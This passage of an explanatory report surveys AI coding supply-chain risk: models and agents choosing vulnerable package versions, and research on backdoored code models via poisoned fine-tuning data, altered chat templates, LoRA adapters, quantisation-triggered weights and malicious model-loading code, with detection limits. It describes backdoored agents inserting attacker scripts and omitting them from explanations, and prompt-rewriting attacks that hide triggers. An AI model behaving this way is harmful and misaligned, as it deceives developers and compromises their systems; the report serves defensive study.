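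Some of this exposure comes from versions the models did not choose. When a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues assumed the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 176 of the 2,728 packages in its requirements files, yet 281 of its 1,000 tasks counted as exposed, so at least 105 of those tasks must have been exposed only through newest releases. Its version comments are better evidence of its own choices, because they gave versions for 95% of packages. In the comments, 46.2% of tasks were exposed. Even if every package without a version had exposed a separate task, versions GPT-5.4 chose would still account for the exposure of at least 34.7% of tasks.

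The benchmark includes only libraries with at least one known vulnerability, which raises the rates. A program that uses a vulnerable version is also not necessarily exploitable, because it may never call the flawed function.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the code could work. They installed the chosen versions under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, which looks for errors such as calls to missing functions without running the program. With version comments, 63.2% of GPT-5.4's answers passed, and about two in five of those included a vulnerable version. For MiniMax M2.5, 52.1% of tasks were exposed, but most answers failed the check, so only 7.6% of all its answers both passed and included a vulnerable version.

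Some old versions fail functional tests, but for reasons unrelated to security. Many old releases need a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes, so they fail to install. On a separate benchmark with test suites, DeepSeek V3.2's answers with version comments passed 16.73% of the time under Python 3.12 and 38.25% under Python 3.10, even though a given package version has the same vulnerabilities under both.

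### Why the same versions recur

Models from different companies often specify the same release. The popular Python library requests has more than 50 published versions, but 75% of the version comments for it were for 2.31.0, which has known vulnerabilities. That version appeared in the output of at least nine of the ten models, as did vulnerable releases of the web frameworks Flask and Django REST framework.

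Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since a release that has been available for years appears in more tutorials, answers and manifests than a new one. The median release date of the versions each model chose was 9 to 31 months before that model's knowledge cutoff. Qwen3.5, which had the latest cutoff (January 2026), had the longest lag. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing a model's training data.

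Django 6.0.1, the most frequent vulnerable version in the paper's count, is weaker evidence than its 400 occurrences across all ten models suggest. It came out in January 2026, after the training data of nine of the models ended, so most of the occurrences probably come from the rule that fills in missing versions.

Lack of information does not fully explain the vulnerable choices, because between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities in each model's chosen versions were public before its knowledge cutoff. Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions lowered the share of exposed tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving the models a list of safer versions reduced the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some exposure remained because a few libraries had no release without a known vulnerability, and because the models added packages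 that were not on the list.

### What agents choose in real projects

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to popular GitHub projects. Coding agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618. The researchers counted a version as vulnerable only if the vulnerability was already public when the pull request was opened.

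| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixes minus introductions) | -98 | +1,316 |

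A new major version often changes how a package works, so the agents' mistakes tend to be harder to repair. The net effect depends on both how often each group introduced new vulnerabilities and how often it fixed old ones. Fixes made up 1.55% of the agents' dependency changes and 3.10% of people's.

These differences don't show that an agent would do worse than a person on the same task, because the two groups seem to have been doing different work. The people's requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for the agents' requests. Some of the people may have set out to update old packages, while the agents were building features.

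The totals also depend on how researchers read manifests. Twist and Zhang, who used most of the same agent requests, counted 2,128 new dependencies, while Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 24,000 additions. Singla and colleagues covered more programming languages, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

### Why the two rates differ so much

PinTrace's rates with version comments are roughly 15 to 23 times the agents' 2.46%. The two studies count different things in different settings.

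| | Wang and colleagues | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the version | A model answering a single question | A coding agent working on a GitHub project |
| Packages included | Libraries with at least one known vulnerability | Any package the agent added or updated |
| Vulnerabilities that count | Those in the database in February 2026 | Those public when the agent opened the request |
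| Unit | A task, which counts if any of its packages is vulnerable | A single package |

The unit matters because one vulnerable package is enough to expose a task. If each package had a 2.46% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others, a task with six packages would have a 14% chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0246)⁶ ≈ 0.14

But the unit of counting explains only part of the gap. PinTrace's per-package rates with version comments are still 32.85% to 45.78%. The rest must come mainly from differences in the settings. PinTrace leaves out packages with no recorded vulnerability and makes the model give a version from memory, while an agent can read the project's files and use an installer that looks up the current release.

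*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined resources, such as JavaScript libraries, that generated code loads from a web address. For four models that are now outdated, between 4.58% and 6.97% of these resources were versions with known vulnerabilities. The rates from these studies use different units and are not interchangeable, so a team that wants to know its own risk has to measure the packages its own agents choose.

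### What a benchmark would have to score

Most coding benchmarks run an agent's code and check whether the tests pass. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark called DepDec-Bench that would also score the agent's dependency choices. It would check five things:

- whether the agent uses a suitable package that the project already has;
- whether it adds packages it does not need;
- whether its choices follow the project's rules, such as a list of approved packages;
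- whether it avoids versions with vulnerabilities known on a fixed reference date;
- how large an upgrade a bad choice would require.

In one proposed task, an agent must fix how a program reads dates without adding a dependency. The agent passes if it uses the date library already in the project, but fails if it installs another library or writes its own date-reading code, even if all the tests pass.

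DepDec-Bench, a proposed benchmark with no results yet for any model, would give each task in two forms, one that states the security rules and one that omits them. This would distinguish agents that can follow a security rule from those that choose well without being told. The second form is difficult to score because many dependency choices have no single right answer, and projects rarely record the alternatives their developers considered.

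### Blocking old versions before an agent saves them

Checks can also run while an agent works. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool that stops agents from declaring stale dependencies. A dependency is stale if its entry in the manifest does not allow the package's latest release.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each task is a feature request that doesn't mention dependencies. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the coding agent OpenCode. Each model attempted every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for 720 runs in total.

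Without YUL, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs that used the expected package (29%), and DeepSeek did so in 54 of 139 (39%). Both agents declared stale versions in every run involving GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, where they wrote version tags from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Excluding those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared a stale version in Python or npm projects, where they mostly used installers that look up the latest release or wrote version ranges that allow it.

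YUL is a *hook*, a program that the agent's software runs automatically at a set point, in this case before a tool call. Suppose an agent tries to write a manifest that pins the numerical library NumPy to version 1.26.4. YUL looks up the latest release, finds 2.5.4, blocks the write and sends the agent a message with the newer version number. The agent has to try again, and YUL checks that attempt too. YUL also checks versions named in install commands and rejects hallucinated package names.

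With YUL installed, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs (93%) and DeepSeek in 52 of 54 (96%). Two of the five failures occurred because YUL could not read an unusual part of a manifest, and one because the agent kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated the correction as untrustworthy. It treated the message as a possible attack in 11 runs, because OpenCode presents YUL's message as an error from the writing tool without naming its source. Claude Code instructs the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user.

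Sharma and colleagues did not check how many of the stale versions had known vulnerabilities. An old release can be safe, and an attacker who takes over a package can make its latest release dangerous. In March 2026, for example, someone used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of the JavaScript library axios. A tool that requires the latest release would steer agents towards such a version while the registry listed it as the latest.

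Some projects therefore delay updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters of a waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates. The most common delay was seven days. A team could require the newest release that is at least a week old and has no known vulnerability, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

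### One more unsafe choice looks like a mistake

Coding agents already choose vulnerable package versions so often that a deliberate choice would be hard to recognize. In Singla and colleagues' sample, agents chose vulnerable versions 924 times. If a tampered model had added ten more, a reviewer who found one would have had little reason to suspect an attack, since the project's tests could pass and an untampered model might have made the same choice.

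Comparing the model with others may not help either, because an attacker could train it to prefer a vulnerable version that other models also choose often, such as requests 2.31.0. The attack would make a common mistake more frequent in the projects the attacker cares about, so finding it would require many observations of the same model in those projects.

A team can block a known-vulnerable version without working out why the model chose it. Checking a vulnerability database will flag the version whether the model learned it from old tutorials or an attacker trained the model to prefer it. But the check won't catch a new malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

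## Poisoned code models and why their suggestions pass tests

An attacker who changes a model's training can choose which mistakes the model makes, and when. Researchers have been poisoning models this way since 2020, mostly to make them write insecure code. Their experiments show how little poisoned data an attack needs, and are the best available evidence on whether an attacker could make a model suggest a malicious package.

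### From one insecure word to whole programs

Code models are usually pretrained on a large collection of text and code to learn general patterns, then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples suited to a task. Most of the experiments poison the fine-tuning data because repeating fine-tuning takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Roei Schuster and colleagues poisoned two systems that suggest the next piece of a line of code. When a programmer was about to choose an encryption mode, the systems recommended ECB, which is insecure. In a targeted version, they did so only in files resembling those of one chosen project. The attacker did not need to modify the victim's files.

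The poisoned training examples in this attack contained the insecure code in plain view, so a static analyser, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it, could find them. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, ran one with a suitable rule and found every poisoned file. They then built two attacks that avoid this check. COVERT puts the insecure code in comments, which analysers usually skip but models learn from. TrojanPuzzle also leaves out the most suspicious part of that code, and the model learns to fill the gap with a word from the programmer's own code.

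The TrojanPuzzle study poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data and collected ten completions for each test prompt. An attack succeeded on a prompt if at least one of the ten completions was insecure. On a model with 350 million weights, the original attack succeeded on 41.88% of prompts, COVERT on 41.25% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.42%. A programmer who sees only one suggestion would see insecure code from the attack less often.

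Hossen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Code Large Language Models*, attacked models that follow written instructions. They added a trigger phrase and malicious code to 81 of 16,393 training examples, about 0.5%, and fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion weights each. When a prompt contained the phrase, 76% to 86% of single answers included malicious code, as classified by another language model, GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 labeled only 0.5% to 1.2% of answers from clean models as malicious, so false alarms can't explain the result.

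*Double Backdoored* (Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, also tested an attack without a trigger phrase. The models added malicious code when a request involved managing an operating system, such as handling files or configuring a network. With 162 poisoned examples (1%), the success rate was 75% to 86%.

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (*Poison with Style*, 2026) used an even more ordinary trigger, the layout of the programmer's code. Many projects require a standard layout, which software applies automatically. The researchers trained a model with 32 billion weights so that, when the surrounding code followed one particular style, it wrote code that failed to check its input properly. It did so for up to 95% of prompts in that style, while its scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 6%.

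These success rates do not form a trend, because each study defined and tested success differently. For the same reason, Basic and Giaretta (2026) declined to compare vulnerability rates across the 102 studies of language models and code security they reviewed in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*.

### BadSeek and a backdoor for the Linux kernel

An attacker can publish an altered copy of an open model without having to tamper with another organisation's data. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with BadSeek, a modified copy of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a line that loads a script from a domain its maker owns. Whoever controls the domain could then run code in visitors' browsers.

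A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. The model normally reads a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever deploys it, before the user's request. BadSeek's maker changed only the first layer, so that it turns a harmless system prompt into roughly the numbers that a prompt with an added malicious instruction would have produced. The other layers then follow that instruction as if it had been in the text. The training used fewer than 100 example prompts and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

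BadSeek has the same structure as the original model and runs on the same software. Comparing their weights shows that the first layer differs, but not what the difference does. A publisher could falsely describe the change as a small improvement. BadSeek reveals the hidden instruction if asked for its instructions, but according to the post, more training would easily remove this flaw. The post gives examples but no success rates, so it doesn't establish how reliable the backdoor is.

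Mada measured reliability in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada works for AISLE, which sells AI security software and so benefits from concern about such attacks. For the experiment, Mada trained a small adapter for each of five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models had to fix security flaws in any project, but also add a harmless marker line if the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

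All five models added the marker in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 others, and every fix was correct. Of the kernel tests, 463 involved files that were not in the training data, so the models had learned to recognise the kernel in general. The computing cost was about $30. The marker could still appear outside the kernel, because zero markers in 328 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9% at 95% confidence.

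### A hostile package through the prompt

Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) came closer to a package attack in *AKRASIA*, but without changing any weights. They tested six reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer), including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The attacker can rewrite a user's prompt before it reaches the model, for example by running a service that promises to improve prompts. The attacker adds worked examples that teach the model a trigger and a payload, and can also instruct the model to leave both out of its explanation.

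With one of the four payloads, the model writes a program that solves the user's task but also installs the attacker's package and calls one of its functions, which gives the attacker remote access to the machine. The study's highest average success rate was 99.34%, which is not necessarily the rate for the package payload. The attack remained effective in 14 of 18 tests against automated defences. Two experienced developers inspected 35 samples and missed the attack in up to 80% of settings, but two people are too few for a reliable estimate.

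The package payload could bypass some of the usual checks because the program runs the installer itself, so the package does not have to appear in the project's manifest. In one example, the program also specified which registry to use. An internal mirror of vetted packages would stop that installation only if the network blocked other registries.

### From insecure code to a hostile package name

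No published experiment appears to have poisoned a model's weights to make it name an attacker's package. *ImportSnare* (2025) steered models towards chosen package names by planting documents that the models retrieved, without changing their weights. The studies that did change weights used other payloads, such as insecure code, malicious commands and harmless markers. Hossen and colleagues told the model that generated their payloads to avoid external libraries where possible. The claim that poisoned weights could make a model suggest a hostile package is therefore an inference from results with other payloads.

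It seems fairly safe to infer that a code model could be poisoned to suggest a hostile package. A package name is shorter than most of the payloads that models have learned to produce, and one payload that Aghakhani and colleagues tested switched libraries. For a program built with the web framework Flask, the poisoned model replaced a safe Flask function with an insecure use of Jinja2, another genuine library. An attacker would need the same kind of switch, but to a hostile package. The success rate of such an attack is unknown.

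If such a model exists, ordinary tests could miss it because they seldom contain the trigger, the hostile package does the job the user asked for, and a small change in the model's suggestions is hard to tell apart from its usual errors.

### Tests seldom contain the trigger

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) observes that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because it activates only under very specific conditions. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) says a poisoned model should perform exactly like a clean one until the trigger appears.

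The size of the problem depends on how common the trigger is. If a share p of all possible test prompts contains it, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Prompts that contain the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 30,000 |
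| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | about 3,000,000 |

Detection also requires the payload to appear and someone to notice it. If a trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 prompts and works 80% of the time, testers need to run about 375,000 prompts for a 95% chance that the payload appears at least once. A popular model may receive ten million real requests, of which about 100 would contain the trigger and about 80 would produce the payload.

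The formula assumes that tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. A benchmark without Linux kernel code, however large, would never reveal Mada's backdoor, but a kernel developer would encounter the marker on the first request. The style trigger that Tran and colleagues used is similar, because in a test set with a single layout, either every prompt contains the trigger or none does.

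A company can therefore learn more from a few hundred tests on its own code than from a much larger public benchmark, especially if it worries about a targeted attack. Mada also recommends testing in the settings an attacker would most want to reach. These tests won't catch a trigger that is absent when they run, such as a future date.

### The hostile package does the job

A test may contain the trigger and still pass. The hostile charting package described earlier draws the correct chart, so a test of the chart passes. Attackers who target weights aim for the same effect. Mada's models fixed the security flaw correctly every time they added the marker.

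Running the test also runs the package, so the hostile code may already have copied passwords from the developer's machine by the time the test passes. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* raises a similar objection to relying on code review, since a developer may run the code locally before anyone reviews it.

Static analysis of the project doesn't solve the problem either, because the project contains only an ordinary import line and the harmful code is inside the package. An analyser has to examine the package itself or match its name against a list of known malware.

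Some benchmarks run code in a closed environment with a fixed set of installed packages, so a program that imports the attacker's package would fail. But a benchmark that reports only the share of tests passed would count this as another wrong answer, and probably nobody would investigate. A security test has to record which packages each answer names or installs, whether or not the program works.

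### Ordinary errors hide a small change

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that roughly 4% to 5% of package mentions by untampered models were hallucinated names. A reviewer may therefore at first mistake an attacker's package for another odd suggestion.

Suppose that 4.0% of a clean model's package mentions are odd and that poisoning raises the share to 4.5%. The number of mentions a tester needs from each model to tell the two rates apart is approximately

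n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.040 and p₂ is 0.045. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 25,500 mentions per model.

A test of that size is affordable, since Churilov's inexpensive study collected about 30,000 mentions from Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. A tester would need more mentions than the formula gives, because the formula is for independent mentions and models repeat some invented names many times.

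A difference in rates is harder to interpret. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by 0.46 percentage points, almost as much as in the example, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with either model. A tester would need a clean copy of the same model to attribute a difference to poisoning, and one may not be available.

An attacker may also settle for a much smaller change. If the hostile package appeared in 1 of every 10,000 mentions, the rate would rise from 4.00% to 4.01%, and a tester would need about 60 million mentions per model to detect the increase.

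Counting how often each package name appears detects poisoning better than comparing overall rates. If poisoning raises the overall rate by half a percentage point and the extra suggestions all name the same package, that package would appear about 128 times in 25,500 mentions. An unfamiliar name near the top of a frequency list is easy to spot. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the suggestions over several packages, or by using a rare trigger so that the name hardly appears in tests.

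### What developers do with poisoned suggestions

If tests miss the payload, a developer may still reject it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied how often that happens. The study divided 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of them security specialists, into three groups of ten. One group used a completion tool, which continues code the developer has begun to type. Another used a generation tool, which writes code from a request in English. The third had no AI tool.

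The participants didn't know that the researchers had used the TrojanPuzzle method to poison the model behind both tools. They had to encrypt social security numbers, look up student records in a database, and run a system command to find an internet address. The triggers were terms that came up naturally in these tasks, such as "sql query". The table shows how many participants in each group wrote code with each flaw and, in brackets, the share who got it from a poisoned suggestion.

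| Flaw in the finished code | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44.4% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11.1% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| Database query open to attack | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| System command open to attack | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

Developers with the generation tool accepted most of the poisoned code. The four security specialists did somewhat better than the others, but three still accepted the fixed key, three the unsafe query and two the unsafe command.

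The database task shows why a comparison group matters. Nine of ten developers wrote an unsafe query without any AI, so the poisoned generation tool changed where the flaw came from without making it more common. Poisoning had the clearest effect on the use of the weak encryption mode. For the system command, the rates were 70% and 20%, but with ten people per group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 7% of the time.

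The study had no group with an unpoisoned AI tool. Clean models also write insecure code, so the study can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using an assistant at all.

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly students with some paid programming experience. Of the 44 who explained why they trusted generation tools, 28 said that the code worked correctly, but a malicious package can also work as promised. Only three participants mentioned security as a reason for distrusting either kind of tool.

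The acceptance rates suggest that i, the chance that someone installs a suggested package, could be high. They don't measure i, because the payloads were insecure code and two of the three tasks told participants which library or module to use. A developer might hesitate over an unfamiliar package name, or might install the package as readily as the participants copied the code. A coding agent with permission to install packages may install it without asking the developer.

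### Tracing a bad suggestion back to the training data

Once somebody discovers a malicious suggestion, the organisation that trained the model can look for its source. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present a tool for this called CodeTracer. It works in three steps:

1. A separate language model reads the prompt and the bad completion, and describes the unsafe behaviour in a form that doesn't depend on details such as variable names.
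2. A search program compares the malicious code with every function in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar examples.
3. The language model checks each of these examples for the same unsafe behaviour and flags those that match.

Tests of CodeTracer covered eight known attacks and three kinds of insecure code. Most used 20 poisoned examples hidden among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned examples, while ten other methods usually missed more than half. Removing the flagged examples cut the attack success rate to 3% or less. Tracing one bad completion took less than a minute and cost $0.33.

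CodeTracer also flags some clean examples. In one case it flagged 40 of 80,000, which was twice the number of poisoned examples, so only about a third of the flagged examples were poisoned. These false positives matter little if the trainer just deletes everything flagged, since losing 40 clean examples is harmless, but they matter more if the trainer wants to accuse the contributors.

The method needs the complete fine-tuning data, which someone who only downloads the weights usually doesn't have. It assumes the pretrained model was clean, so it can't trace poison introduced during pretraining. It also depends on honest reports, because an attacker could submit a fabricated completion to cast suspicion on innocent data. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports, and leave coding agents to future work.

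They did not test hostile package names. An import line contains little behaviour for the language model to describe, but a trainer could search the fine-tuning data for the package name directly. That search could fail if the attacker had disguised the name or left part of it out, as TrojanPuzzle does with its payloads. Either search can begin only after someone has recognised the package as hostile.

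## Chat templates, adapters and other files shipped with the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data or by altering files that come with the weights. Several of these files affect what the model writes, and the attacker can alter some of them without training anything.

### Chat templates

A *chat template* is a small program that joins the separate messages of a conversation, in order, into the single text that a language model reads. It marks each message as coming from the system prompt, the user or the model, and it can also add descriptions of the tools the model may call. The software that runs the model executes the template for every request.

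Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. An attacker can add a condition that inserts a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The model treats this instruction as if it came from whoever deployed the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors by adding fewer than ten lines to templates, which can run to hundreds of lines.

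Their attacker downloads an open model in GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and template into one file. The attacker replaces the template and publishes the new file on a hub such as Hugging Face, without changing the weights or training data, or accessing the victim's computer. The attack is plausible because developers usually release full-size weights, while volunteers produce the smaller GGUF copies that many people run.

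The study covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. With the original template and no trigger, average accuracy was 89.6%. Adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

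The effect varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped from 97.2% to 0.2%, but Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models did worse under attack. Fogel and colleagues suspect that better models follow hidden instructions more faithfully, though they did not establish the cause.

In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include an attacker's web address. They included it in 90% of answers when told to make it visible, 81% when told to put it in a hidden comment and 67% when told to encode it. They never included it unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present.

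Without the trigger, the original and altered templates produce exactly the same text, so testers can't distinguish them by checking the model's answers to any number of ordinary questions.

The scanners on Hugging Face did not detect the attack either. They check for malware, unsafe file formats and known vulnerabilities, and a template that only rearranges text contains none of these. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models, documented one completed scan that raised no warnings, and then removed the files. Hugging Face told them in June 2025 that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

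### What an altered template does to an agent

The same researchers altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a coding model, and ran it in the coding agent OpenHands. The trigger was a phrase that developers might naturally use when preparing an application for release. The agent built clean web applications in five trials without the phrase. When the phrase was included in five other trials, the agent also added a line that loads a script from the attacker's server, and did not mention the line in its explanation.

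The payload was a script, so the trials don't measure how reliably a template could make an agent install a package. But the template only delivers an instruction, and an attacker could write an instruction that names a package. A team that checks only its manifest would also miss the script, because a web page can load code from a URL without an entry in the manifest.

Two benchmarks provide larger samples, totaling 3,868 runs. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents carry out an attacker's instructions, the triggered attack succeeded in 68.9% of runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's lower rate is weak evidence of resistance because the model often worked on the user's task instead or ran out of space while reasoning.

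On the second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83.0% of runs with Mistral-8B. One defence, instructional prevention, cut this rate to 36.2%, although the study's abstract says the attack bypassed every defence tested. This defence also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task. Two other defences hardly changed the rate.

A better check is to extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they consider the method impractical at scale because many organisations change templates for good reasons. If a team uses only a handful of models, however, a person can read every difference. Even a hub might manage this, since Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. A team using the llama.cpp server can also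 avoid the bundled template by loading one from a separate file.

### Adapters

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds small corrections to a model's weights:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of weights in the original model, and B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are easy to share. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that people download them without any institutional review.

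Mada's Linux kernel experiment showed that a small adapter can carry a reliable backdoor. *The Philosopher's Stone* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that was closer to installing a hostile package. A tampered adapter made an agent download malware when a prompt contained the trigger, with a success rate of up to 86%.

An attacker can backdoor a useful adapter that someone else built, even without its original training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this to six public adapters, including one that writes database queries, in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*. The altered versions still did their original jobs, so good performance on the advertised task is poor evidence that an adapter is safe.

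Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how many poisoned training examples it takes to plant a backdoor in an adapter. The adapter turned a model with 1.5 billion weights into a filter for prompt injection, which is text meant to give a model unauthorised instructions. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the filter let through all 60 malicious test prompts that contained the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this model, but five gave the backdoor a 58% success rate on a model with 7 billion weights.

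Lelle also tried to detect poisoned adapters from their weights, without running them. On the smaller model, one statistic ranked every poisoned adapter above every clean one. On the larger model, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Detection by running the adapters on varied phrases transferred better between models. On the smaller model, it caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters without false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that a hub may have to assess many adapters before it runs any of them, so screening by weights would still be valuable there.

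Some triggers are much harder to find by testing. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) evaluates a defence against five kinds of adapter backdoor, one of which activates only when three triggers appear together. If each trigger independently appears in 1 in 100 prompts, all three appear together in 1 in a million.

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns that some serving software can add a downloaded adapter to a model already in use. Tests of the original model don't cover the combination, so a team has to test the model again with the adapter attached.

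### Quantised copies

Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. *Quantisation* rounds them to a coarser set of values so that the model needs less memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes instead of 18.

Suppose the rounding goes to the nearest tenth. Both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3, so two different originals can produce the same rounded copy. An attacker can exploit this to publish an original that behaves normally but turns malicious when someone quantises it. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe the problem as a class of models M′ that all satisfy

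Q(M′) = Q(M)

where Q is the rounding method. Models in this class can behave differently before rounding, but they become identical afterwards. A safe result for one of them therefore doesn't certify the copy they share. In tests on synthetic military messages, translation models never swapped friend and enemy at 16 bits, but did so in up to 85.02% of cases after quantisation. The regular wording of such messages may have made the attack easier.

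A trustworthy converter doesn't prevent this attack. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker publishes only the original model and an honest volunteer converts it to GGUF. They tested three models and nine GGUF settings, and report that quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, extended the attack to models that call tools. In one version, a trigger made the model call a tool of the attacker's choice. At full precision, none of the six models produced the payload, even when the test prompts contained the trigger. After quantisation, the attack succeeded 76% to 100% of the time across models and attacks. These figures are for whichever of three formats worked best for the attacker in each case, so the rate for a format chosen at random could be lower. In a small test of two other conversion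 methods, the rate was 87% with one and zero with the other.

In another demonstration, Liu and Yan ran the same model file at two precision settings. The model behaved normally at 16 bits but carried out the attack on every probe at 4 bits. The software rounded the weights while loading the model, so the file and its hash were the same both times. A record of what a team tested therefore has to include the precision setting as well as the hash.

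### Code that runs when a model loads

A data-only format such as safetensors stops a weights file from running code when it loads. But a model with an unusual design may need its own Python code, which the loader runs if the user permits it, often through the `trust_remote_code` setting. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face needed this permission.

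Their attack steals secrets from a company that fine-tunes such a model on private data. During training, the model's code searches for strings that resemble passwords or access keys and makes the model memorise them. Once the company offers the model as an online service, the attacker retrieves the secrets with specially constructed questions. Disconnecting the training machine from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the secrets are stored in the weights that the company later deploys.

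Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in the training data for three tasks and recovered 98.38% to 100% of them exactly from a 3-billion-parameter model. The model's scores on its intended tasks fell by 1.0% to 2.9%. Secrets made up about 0.37% of the training text, and recovery fell to 66.92% when that share rose to 0.68%.

Four static analysers raised no alerts about the code. In 30 reviews, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol called it unusual engineering but did not identify the theft. A training method that limits what a model learns from any single example reduced recovery to zero. However, it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and malicious model code could switch it off. Refusing custom code and removing secrets from training data are simpler precautions.

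If a company's training data includes a token for publishing to a package registry, someone who steals the token through this attack can also release a malicious version of the company's own package. A list of approved package names would not stop that release, because the name is already on the list.

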